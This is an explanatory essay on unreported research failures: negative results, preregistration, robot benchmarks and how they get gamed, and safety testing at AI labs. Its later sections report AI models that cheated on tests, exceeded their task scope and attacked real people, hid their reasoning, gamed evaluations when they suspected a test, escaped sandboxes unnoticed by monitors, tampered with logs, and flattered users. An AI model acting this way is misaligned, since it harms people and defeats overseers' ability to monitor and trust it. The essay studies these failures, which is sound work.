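The usual explanation for unreported failures is that reviewers favor methods that perform better. Conferences ask reviewers to judge novelty, significance and relevance, which are hard to measure. In *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue that reviewers judge performance instead, so a paper whose new method doesn't beat existing ones is unlikely to be accepted. They admit that this has happened to some of their own papers. Their argument is plausible, but they don't compare how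 reviewers treat similar papers that report better and worse performance.

Many failures never reach a reviewer because researchers don't write them up. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a 2014 study of social science experiments, which found that researchers never wrote up about two thirds of the null results. Reviewers may still be partly responsible, since researchers who expect a rejection may not bother to write.

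Publication pressure probably makes this worse. *Surviving the Paper Deluge*, a 2026 reading study by Billard, Detry and colleagues for the IEEE's robotics society, reports that submissions to robotics journals rose by 26% in 2023 and 31% in 2024, or about 65% over the two years. The time from submission to publication halved. These figures show that researchers are in a hurry, but they don't measure what researchers leave out as a result.

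Billard and colleagues read 347 papers from 2024 on teaching robots by demonstration. Many of the papers applied new AI methods to problems that already had solutions, without comparing the new methods with the existing ones. Some researchers may have skipped the comparison because they expected the new method to do worse, while others may not have known about the older work.

Page limits are a weaker explanation, because a list of failed attempts can go in an appendix. Karl and colleagues mention an influential, though not peer-reviewed, 2018 paper by Redmon and Farhadi that has a section on what didn't work.

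A failed idea is also hard to interpret. A researcher who drops an idea after two weeks often can't tell whether the idea or her code was at fault, as with the OPT-175B team's attempt to replace AdamW. To find out, she would have to keep working on an idea she has already dropped.

Finally, writing up failures takes time and mostly helps other people. A student who tried 200 settings and spent ten minutes explaining each of the 199 she didn't use would need about 33 hours, and her rivals could then avoid the same dead ends. Karl and colleagues cite a 2021 game theory paper in which competing researchers prefer to publish negative results only if competition is not too fierce. The most popular areas of machine learning are probably too competitive for that.

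### Should anyone publish them?

There is a good case for leaving most failures unreported. Many failed runs come from bugs or bad settings, so other labs would learn little from them about the idea being tested, and readers already have too much to read. Billard and colleagues estimate that the 347 papers they assessed would take one person two to eight weeks of full-time work, and they judged only 69 (20%) notable. Adding ten reports of failed attempts to each paper, at five minutes per report, would add 289 hours of reading.

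Karl and colleagues reply that a positive result can also come from lucky settings or a convenient choice of data, and that reviewers should demand careful experiments either way. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a bug is more likely to break a good method than to make a bad one look good. Karl and colleagues themselves accept that people associate coding errors more with negative results.

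The objection applies to failed ideas and abandoned runs, not to failed trials, which a paper can report just by giving the denominator.

How much a failed idea tells other labs depends on how likely a good idea was to fail the same test. Suppose a reader gives a new method even odds of working, and a useless method would fail the test 95% of the time. In a quick first attempt, a good method might fail 60% of the time because of bugs and bad settings. In a careful test, where the lab has matched the baseline's published score, tuned both methods and used several seeds, a good method might fail only 10% of the time. With the odds formula from the first section:

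odds after a quick failure = 1 × 0.60 / 0.95 = 0.63, a 39% chance that the method works

odds after a careful failure = 1 × 0.10 / 0.95 = 0.11, a 10% chance

A quick test that fails barely changes a reader's view of the method. Even a careful test that fails is of little use if nobody expected the method to work, so Karl and colleagues want reviewers to ask whether a negative result is surprising. They also want researchers to share usable code and explain why the method failed.

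Explaining why a method fails can be more useful than just reporting that it failed. In 1994, Bengio and others showed why networks that process sequences have trouble learning connections between distant parts of a sequence. The signal used to adjust the network shrinks as it travels back through the steps. Three years later, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published the long short-term memory network, which was designed to address this problem.

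### Registered reports

A registered report removes the reward for a positive result. Researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis to a journal before they collect any data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the results.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the results for the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers in psychology. The result was positive in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

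These studies were not randomly assigned to a format. Researchers may choose a registered report when they expect a null result or want to repeat a doubtful experiment, because the format protects them if the experiment fails. Researchers who prefer the format may also be more careful than average. In a randomised test, a journal would take studies whose authors accept either format and assign the format by lottery. Scheel and colleagues call reduced bias "a plausible factor" in the difference, and the comparison cannot support a much stronger claim.

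Some arithmetic helps to separate the possible causes. If researchers reported everything, the share of positive results would be

positive share = (share of true hypotheses × power) + (share of false hypotheses × 0.05)

where power is the chance that a study detects a real effect, and 0.05 is the usual rate of false positives. With 80% power, a common target, the positive share can't exceed 80% even if every hypothesis is true. The 96% in ordinary papers is therefore hard to explain without selective reporting or flexible analysis. The 44% is close to what we'd expect if half of the hypotheses were true (42.5%).

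But if ordinary papers tested safer ideas, and 90% of their hypotheses were true, honest reporting would give 72.5% positive results. Selection would then account for only about 24 of the 52 points between the two formats. Registered reports very probably change what psychologists report, but these figures don't show by how much. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, wrote that there was still relatively little evidence on whether the format was working as intended.

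### Preregistration in machine learning

In a weaker form of preregistration, researchers post a time-stamped plan that no journal has reviewed. Readers can then see which analyses the researchers planned, but a study with disappointing results may still go unpublished. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) points out that discussions of preregistration are often unclear about whether anyone reviews the plan.

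Machine learning researchers have tried the stronger version. After a small trial in computer vision, a workshop at the 2020 NeurIPS conference accepted papers before their authors ran the experiments. The organisers explain in NeurIPS's *The pre-registration experiment* that reviewers had to judge the argument and the design because there were no scores to compare. PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* lists 23 papers but doesn't tally the positive and negative results, so machine learning has no equivalent of psychology's 44%.

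A second workshop followed in 2021. That year, *Preregistering NLP research*, by van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, argued for registered reports in language research. In 2024, however, Karl and colleagues wrote that preregistration "has not caught on" in machine learning. They blamed the field's speed and researchers' need to change plans as they go. Waiting months for reviewers to approve an experiment is unappealing to a team that can train a model overnight.

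Registering a plan in advance could prevent some common mistakes. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to predict how many times people will share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least 10 shares can be almost 100% accurate, while one that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. The first result sounds far better, but few posts get 10 shares. If 1% of them did, a program that always answered "no" would be 99% accurate. A researcher who tried both models could publish only the first.

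Hofman and colleagues propose two short forms. The researcher completes the first before any training, stating the question, the data, the measure of success and the baselines, and completes the second before looking at the test data. Several machine learning researchers who tried the forms on an example problem might have produced biased estimates without them. This was a small interview study, so it suggests that the forms can help but doesn't show how often.

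Researchers can also fail to follow their own procedure. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) is a study of ways to make language models smaller. Its team put each plan in a public repository before the pilot experiment, kept a list of every idea (including abandoned ones) and published a negative result. The team had also written a script to enforce preregistration but found no evidence that it had ever run, which readers know only because the team disclosed it.

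Karl and colleagues suggest a compromise for conferences. Authors would first submit the idea and experimental design without the results, even if they had already run the experiments. Reviewers would make an initial decision before seeing the results in a second round. This would take less time than a registered report and reduce reviewers' bias, but it wouldn't stop authors from submitting only the projects that worked.

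### Checklists

Conference checklists call for much less from researchers. In its checklist, NeurIPS asks authors to disclose whether the whole project needed more computing than the reported experiments, for example because of omitted failed experiments. If they answer "yes", readers learn that unreported runs exist, but not how many there were or what happened in them.

The evidence for checklists is mostly about sharing code. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau et al., 2021) reports that the share of accepted NeurIPS papers with code rose from about half in 2018 to about three quarters in 2019, when the conference introduced a checklist. The conference also introduced a code-sharing policy at the same time, which may explain most of the increase.

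The released code is also often incomplete, as the audit by Iversen and colleagues showed. Neither study measured whether authors reported more failures.

### Places to publish negative results

The "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" workshop, held at NeurIPS, invites unexpected negative results. Its 2023 edition was about the ways large general-purpose models fail. A separate workshop covers negative results in language research.

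Offering researchers somewhere to publish negative results evidently isn't enough. According to Karl and colleagues, an online journal for negative results in language research and machine learning has had little activity in recent years, and nobody followed up a 2011 special issue on unexpected results. Workshops may do better because a short paper takes less work and leads to a discussion.

These venues have published failures that might otherwise have gone unpublished, but nobody has measured how much the venues changed reporting overall. Their papers also can't show how often ideas fail, because the workshops look for surprising failures and authors choose which ones to submit.

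It may be easier to get people to report other researchers' failures than their own. Karl and colleagues want special tracks and funding for replications, and the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge now has an official track at NeurIPS. The volunteers who tested ICML 2026 papers disputed claims in hundreds of them, far more than a workshop could publish. But someone who attacks another lab's result has a reason to find fault, and refutations can be wrong. Refutations also cover only published papers, so failures in abandoned projects stay unreported.

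Karl and colleagues also suggest that competition organisers, who often ask winners to write a paper about their method, ask them to include what they tried first. This would take almost no extra effort, and the winners lose nothing by admitting to failures because they already know the paper will appear. A 2022 competition on identifying wildlife in photographs encouraged such reporting.

### Taking the trials away from the authors

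In robotics, independent testing can deal with the problem of trial 17, because the student can't quietly repeat a trial that somebody else runs.

*RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes an online service for testing policies on real robots. Its organisers first measured how much the tester affects the results. They had three groups test the same models on two tasks: people who had collected the training data, people who had never seen the task, and people who had built the model. The model builders got better results. They watched where the robot succeeded and moved the objects towards those places in later trials, in a way that looked random. The organisers call this the "sweet-spot effect". Newcomers' results were unstable, partly because they sometimes placed objects in a good or bad spot by accident.

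RoboChallenge therefore uses its own testers. They position the objects to match a saved image from a human demonstration, using the overlay technique that Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend. The lab that built the model connects to the robot only over the internet. If the hardware breaks, the organisers cancel the test and resume it after the repair, so the lab can't dismiss a model's failure as a hardware fault.

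The published results include many failures. In the first set of tests, the best model, π0.5, tried each of 30 tasks ten times and succeeded in about 43% of trials. It failed every trial on seven tasks, including making a sandwich and watering a plant. A lab that picked its own tasks could have left those seven out. RoboChallenge also releases all the videos. By May 2026, it had run 41,969 trials, and the top model succeeded about 60% of the time (Emily Chen, *RoboChallenge Annual Report*, 2026).

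In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), a central server sends a volunteer two policies without naming them. The volunteer chooses a task, runs one policy, puts the objects back in the same places and runs the other. She then scores each policy's progress on the task, chooses the better one and explains why. Labs earn one comparison of their own policies for each comparison they run for others.

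| Decision | Typical paper | RoboChallenge | RoboArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks to test | The lab | The organisers | A volunteer |
| Where the objects start | The lab | A tester with a saved image | The volunteer, who matches the two trials |
| Whether the robot succeeded | The lab | The tester | The volunteer, without the policies' names |
| Who runs the policy's software | The lab | The lab | Usually the lab |

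To combine the comparisons into a ranking, RoboArena starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy a strength θ:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB))

A program finds the policy strengths that best fit the results. Atreya and colleagues add terms for task difficulty, since two policies are hard to tell apart on a task that is trivial or impossible for both.

RoboArena's ranking was tested with 612 comparisons, each between two of seven policies. After each comparison, the volunteer ran the other five policies on the same task, making 4,284 trials in total. The ranking agreed with the full results better than a conventional test on 17 fixed tasks did. This check somewhat favoured RoboArena, because the full results came from the same tasks as its comparisons. Gao and colleagues also point out that a ranking doesn't give the success rate on any particular task, which someone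 deciding whether to use a robot needs to know.

### How labs can regain control

In June 2026, RoboArena's maintainers reported "some evidence of benchmark manipulation" (Pertsch, 2026, *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*). Some teams had volunteered to test policies but often didn't finish their assigned comparisons, according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* (Paxton, 2026). The maintainers removed the affected results and marked policies with few comparisons, according to *HATCH* (Charania, 2026).

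Unfinished comparisons can badly skew results. If two policies are equally good and a team abandons half of the comparisons its own policy is losing, 50 wins and 25 losses remain out of every 100 comparisons, so its policy appears to win 67% of the time. Neither Paxton nor Charania describes a team doing exactly this, and some comparisons may have ended because a computer crashed. Hiding the policies' names should make it harder for a team to favour its own, but volunteers receive the internet address of each policy's server, and a team might recognise its own address. Atreya and colleagues warned in 2025 that they had not tested their system against people who tried to distort the results.

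One solution is to pay the testers. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RoboColosseum* that tests that depend on students and volunteers are hard to sustain, and they hired up to 30 full-time operators. In September and October 2026, the project ran 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories. In separate tests, no policy completed any of the five tasks for a humanoid robot. *RoboColosseum* reports this result and the policies' partial progress, which averaged between 13.3% and 23.2%.

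The project also found that policy rankings on different robots agreed only weakly, with a score of 0.24 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). A lab that chose its own tests could therefore probably find a robot on which a mediocre policy looked good.

Independent testers still can't verify everything about the systems they test. Yakefu and colleagues admit they can't check which model a lab is running, or whether a person is secretly controlling the robot. They ask labs to publish their models and code. Independent tests can also be small. *RoboDojo* (2026) ran 180 real trials per policy, but only ten per task, and trained each policy with one random seed per type of robot.

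Labs may also be able to choose which result to submit. Stanford (2026) forbids teams in a robot challenge from repeating a test and assembling their entry from the best attempts. LMArena, which ranks language models, lets companies test several versions of a model before release. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the resulting bias quickly vanishes as new users vote. That may be true of the score, but readers don't learn how the unreleased versions did unless someone publishes their results.

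Charania proposes letting labs test themselves in a standard room full of puzzles, where sensors record each success. Labs would submit uncut video, the complete sensor logs and the seed that set the objects' positions. This would prevent a lab from editing out a failure such as a dropped cup. But a lab that could repeat the run might still submit only its best one, unless the organisers counted attempts.

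Of the remedies here, independent testing has the clearest effect on which robot failures reach readers. But it covers only finished policies that a lab agrees to submit, so it misses research ideas that failed earlier.

### Could machines read all the failures?

In an April 2026 paper, Lee responds to the objection that nobody has time to read about failures. Lee argues that researchers left their failures unpublished because finding a relevant report used to take more work than repeating the experiment. Language models can now search huge numbers of reports, so the trade-off has changed. Lee adds that published failures would give models more realistic training data and might make them better at reviewing papers.

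The argument about searching is the most convincing, because failures that each reveal little can add up if a machine collects them. In the earlier example, one quick failure lowered the chance that a method works from 50% to 39%. Ten independent failures of that kind would multiply the odds by 0.63 ten times, leaving a chance of about 1%. A model could look for ten abandoned attempts in ten labs, which no human reader would do.

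The failures may not be independent, though. If all ten labs copied the same default settings or used the same faulty library, the ten reports would contain little more information than one. The model would also need data from the labs where the method worked, because failures alone would make every method look ineffective.

It is less clear whether models can identify which failures matter. Billard and colleagues gave their robotics papers to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model was often better than the human readers at extracting facts, such as the number of demonstrations, but its judgments about which papers were notable differed from theirs much more. People also disagree about this, so the model wasn't necessarily wrong, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. But a useful search has to separate a sound negative result from a bug, and Lee warns that unsorted failures could make a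 model's predictions worse.

Lee has not tested the main claims. One proposed experiment would ask models to predict the outcomes of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, to see whether they are too optimistic. The trials would need to have finished after the models' training data ends, because the models may already have read earlier results. The best existing evidence is a 2025 chemistry study Lee cites, in which failed reactions improved a language model's predictions. Unlike a failed reaction, which has a clear set of ingredients and conditions, an abandoned training run may have only a nickname and the label "Stopped by user".

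The proposal's biggest gap is that making failure reports less work to read doesn't make them more rewarding to write. Lee offers no plan for this and concedes that "a failure publication system that no one uses solves nothing." Language models could reduce the work of writing by drafting reports from a lab's experiment tracker. They could list the settings and scores of all 199 unused runs in minutes, but they couldn't recover a reason that the student never wrote down. She would also still have to be willing to let her rivals read the report.

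## How do frontier AI companies find and record failures in safety tests?

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. Before releasing a model, they test whether it could help someone do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks, and whether it tends to cheat or ignore limits people have set. They publish the results in a document called a system card. Like robotics labs, they run trials, score them and decide which ones to count.

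### The steps of a safety test

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated network. The task stood in for a real break-in, which testers can't safely attempt.

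The testers then have to draw out the most the model can do, which they call elicitation. AISI tested Mythos 5 with internet access, which a real attacker would have, and without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. Testers can also write better instructions, supply better tools or allow more attempts. Allowing repeated attempts makes this kind of test more realistic because an attacker can try again too, whereas retakes make a robot video misleading. A model that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50.

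A program can score a trial by checking whether the model found the flag, but open-ended work needs a judge. Anthropic had teams use Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, to write reports on biology scenarios. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results from the system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

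The testers also keep a transcript, the full record of what the model read, wrote and did. It is far more complete than a robot's log because nearly everything the model does passes through text, but it doesn't show what happened inside the model between reading and writing.

Finally, the company judges whether the results cross a threshold that calls for stronger precautions. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its higher threshold for biology. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what score would have crossed it.

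### When a low score is good news

Researchers who write a paper about a model's abilities want the model to score high. If a new model gets 3% on a test where the old one got 60%, they will suspect a bug and look for it. On a test for a dangerous ability, a score of 3% is reassuring and lets the company release the model with fewer precautions. The same bug could cause the low score here too, but the company has much less reason to look for it.

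Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can carry out some dangerous task, which is odds of 1 to 4. A working test would give a capable model a low score 10% of the time, and an incapable model always scores low. Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that the test is broken and nobody could pass it. The odds formula from the first section gives:

odds if the test certainly works = 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025, a 2.4% chance that the model is capable

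odds if the test may be broken = 0.25 × (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.07, a 6.5% chance

The possibility of a broken test nearly triples the remaining risk, and the score itself gives no hint of it.

AISI describes a cybersecurity test that was impossible to solve because it was misconfigured. The model kept trying to cheat, and one attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. A model that gave up would have got the same score without setting off an alert.

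The biology trial of Mythos 5.2 had a milder problem: in the passage Mowshowitz quotes, the teams reported "significant operational issues" with the product and its tools, which did not necessarily reflect the model's ability. Such issues would tend to make a model look less useful to a weapon maker than it is. Anthropic published the complaint, so companies clearly do notice and admit some faults despite the incentive. But readers can't tell how much better the reports would have been with working tools.

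Companies also have some reasons to want high scores. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic advertises "the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model we have released", presumably because customers want help defending their networks. A fault that affected every test would also lower the model's scores in mathematics and programming, where staff would be quick to investigate. The incentive to accept falsely low scores is therefore probably strongest when a fault affects only the dangerous task, in a field where nobody wants to advertise the ability.

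Two cases can't show how often tests break. They are also a skewed sample, because people noticed the problems through an alert in one case and complaints from the teams in the other, rather than through the scores. Testers could catch many unsolvable tests by first running a known solution, much as Weber's critics fed their detectors a known pulse. Where nobody knows a solution, testers face the experimenters' regress, because they can't use this check to tell whether the model failed or the test was broken.

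### How testers catch failures

Reading transcripts is the most direct method and the slowest. AISI built an automatic monitor to look for cheating and revised it several times to reduce false alarms. It also tested the monitor on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, to estimate how many cases the monitor missed. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. The estimate of missed cases may also be too low, since both people and the monitor can miss subtle cheating.

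False alarms are a nuisance because somebody has to read them, whereas nobody sees the missed cases. Suppose a company has 10,000 transcripts, and 10 of them contain serious misbehaviour:

| Monitor | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% and wrongly flags 1% | 9 | 1 | 100 |
| Catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.1% | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The second monitor leaves 16 transcripts to read instead of 109, but it misses four times as many cases. A company that tuned its monitor only to reduce false alarms would choose the second one.

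Repeated trials catch behaviour that appears only sometimes. In AISI's test of Mythos 5, the model went beyond the scope of its task in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. If that was the true rate, a tester who made only five runs would have had a 31% chance of missing the behaviour. The most serious behaviour was rarer. If it occurred in one of the 43 runs, a random sample of five of them would have had only a 12% chance of including it.

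Outside testers can notice what a company overlooks, but they often depend on the company for information. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had ten business days of access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. If a bug had lowered some of those scores, METR could easily have repeated the error in its assessment.

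For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version. Anthropic could therefore correct mistakes but also soften criticism, though METR could have refused to sign.

A company can skip an outside test. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had done so, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*.

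Companies can also make errors when they write up their tests. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Mythos 5, which had described a grading change that was not part of the runs behind the published scores. A day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company removed a quotation that had come from a different model. Both cards list their corrections by date.

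### The over-flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people too much. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's tests. (Sycophancy is the usual term for a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.)

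Experienced staff at OpenAI talk to each new model before launch, and a few of them said that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automatic tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, and OpenAI decided to launch it.

None of the automatic tests before launch measured sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing the risk for a while. The trial with users was misleading on this point, because people often enjoy flattery and a more flattering model was likely to score better.

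OpenAI began rolling out the new model on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes users' complaints about it. By Sunday, about three days after the rollout began, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and its own data that the model was not behaving as intended. Some of its testers had sensed the problem before the launch. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and started restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

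OpenAI's records were good enough to reconstruct the decision but not to isolate the cause, because the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them rewarded the model for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Marin had a similar problem with its second cooldown, when it changed the shuffle and the data at the same time.

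OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics are good. The second promise matters more for the next such failure, because there may be no test for it.

### Three bugs in Claude

Users were also the first to notice when the quality of Anthropic's models dropped in August and early September 2025. The complaints initially looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). A model can give a good answer and then a bad one to the same question, so one bad answer is weak evidence that the model has got worse.

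Three separate bugs in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models caused a drop in the quality of their answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses more often than it should have. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems internally.

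*Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, records how the company's findings changed as it investigated a decline in output quality. On 12 September, Anthropic added another model to the list of those affected. Ten minutes later, more than a month after the decline began, it announced that it had found the causes and put fixes in place. The incident closed on 17 September, when the company published a technical account.

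Once engineers knew what to look for, they could use their records to measure the share of requests the routing bug affected each hour. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to Briefly's summary of the InfoQ article. Anthropic wrote that it doesn't usually share this much technical detail, in a passage quoted in Willison's blog post *Anthropic*. A similar bug might therefore never become public.

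These bugs affected a commercial product, where people complain about bad answers, but nobody complains when a model does badly at a dangerous task. Suppose testers had run such a task on servers with the same fault, with 20 requests per trial and each request having an independent 16% chance of being affected. Only 3% of trials (0.84²⁰) would have been unaffected. The model's score could have dropped, and the company might have taken the lower score as a sign that the model was less dangerous.

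### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 AISI discovered that models had acted against real people unconnected to its cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5 caused the most severe case. AISI (2026) calls the incident serious, though it caused no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so it did not have to break out of a sealed environment, but it used that access for things its task did not cover.

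AISI published a report on 4 August and paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. It promised to tighten internet access, redesign the tests and monitor them in real time before resuming them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The promise of real-time monitoring suggests that nobody had been watching the earlier runs closely enough to step in. By the beginning of October, AISI could resume most of its testing.

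The incident was one of several in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) did things during tests that their operators had not intended. AISI's December post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also refers readers to METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI.

The transcripts survived, so Anthropic could review all nine runs in which Mythos 5 had exceeded its task. AISI's researchers rebuilt the situation in simulation and ran the model again. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in many situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved in similar ways, though less prominently.

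A complete transcript can therefore still mislead. An investigator who read only the model's reasoning might conclude that it had made an honest mistake about who was real. The direct questions make that explanation much less convincing. But the people in the reruns really were simulated, which may have changed how the model behaved.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, as corrected in June, rated the risk from misaligned behaviour as "very low". In the card for Mythos 5.1, the company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm to "low" because the incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Its own tests of Mythos 5 before release had not made it as cautious.

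### Models that suspect a test

A language model may recognise a test and change what it does, unlike a robot policy, which drops a cup just as often whether or not it is in a trial. When AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, in 96% of trials the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

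Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of trials when it suspects nothing and in 1% when it suspects a test. If *s* is the share of trials in which it is suspicious, the testers will measure

measured rate = 1% × s + 10% × (1 − s)

| Share of trials with suspicion | Measured rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 43% | 6.1% |
| 96% | 1.4% |

In the last row, the rate measured in the test is one-seventh of the rate when the model doesn't suspect it is being tested. The made-up rates exaggerate the problem if the model behaves as usual after only wondering whether it is being tested, which is weaker than believing that it is.

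Testers could try to measure the effect by comparing trials in which the model showed suspicion with the others, but with a share of 96%, only four out of 100 trials would be left for comparison. If the model behaved well in all four, its rate of misbehaviour in such trials could still be as high as 53%, by the formula for the 95% upper bound given earlier. The model may also have been suspicious in those four trials without saying so in the transcript.

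Anthropic therefore also uses tools that read the model's internal activity. An investigator with these tools reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores the signs of test awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice. According to the system card, as quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. This figure is compatible with AISI's 96% because it comes from different trials and uses a stricter definition.

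According to the same post, the card gives almost no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This criticism is fair, because readers need that estimate as well as the 43% to correct the measured rate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, already listed among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

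A model that suspects it is in a simulation may not always behave better. In AISI's investigation of Mythos 5, the model seemed to use the idea of a simulation to justify attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model thinks nothing is real. This is sensible because a model that makes this mistake in a test could also make it in real use.

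Good behaviour is harder to interpret than failure, because a clean transcript could result from either better training or the model's awareness of being tested. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about which of these was the reason, according to XenoSpectrum (2026).

### Reasoning that never reaches the transcript

Models can also solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning. AISI tested this with mathematics problems, rated by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes with no written working, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when AISI told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following instructions,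 this second test doesn't show how often they hide anything on their own.

AISI also asked models to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out. The figure for earlier models was below 15%.

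As with robots, the success rate depends on which trials are counted. AISI's 45% figure leaves out the 64% of trials in which the model refused to try. With refusals included, the model got out unnoticed in about 16% of trials (0.36 × 0.45). The 45% figure better describes what the model can do, while the 16% figure better describes what it did in this test. Neither is the monitor's error rate, because some of the other attempts failed for reasons unrelated to the monitor. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

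According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier versions, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own runs, but their written reasoning revealed the attempts. METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully altered its reasoning.

In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

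## Which research habits carry over to published AI safety claims?

The organisation that publishes a system card, like the one behind a robotics paper, both runs the trials and chooses which ones to report. In the most detailed check of such documents, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in spring 2025 for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They looked at tests of chemical and biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

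They compared the reports with STREAM, a reporting standard that all three had helped write. In it, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025) ask companies to state how many questions a test contains, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

Taken together, the companies' tests met 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, but each report met fewer on its own. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of the 19 that applied. OpenAI met 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another.

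These models are now well over a year old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. But they had picked three of the most detailed reports of the time, and some other companies had published no report for their main model.

### Denominators and margins of error

The number of questions in a test is easy to report. Reed and colleagues list it among the details that companies could have copied from the paper that introduced the test, so some reports evidently left it out.

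Anthropic disclosed that a private test of bioweapons knowledge had 33 questions. If a model answers 20 of 33 questions correctly (61%), the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 75%. A company with a danger threshold of 70% could not tell from this score whether the model had crossed it.

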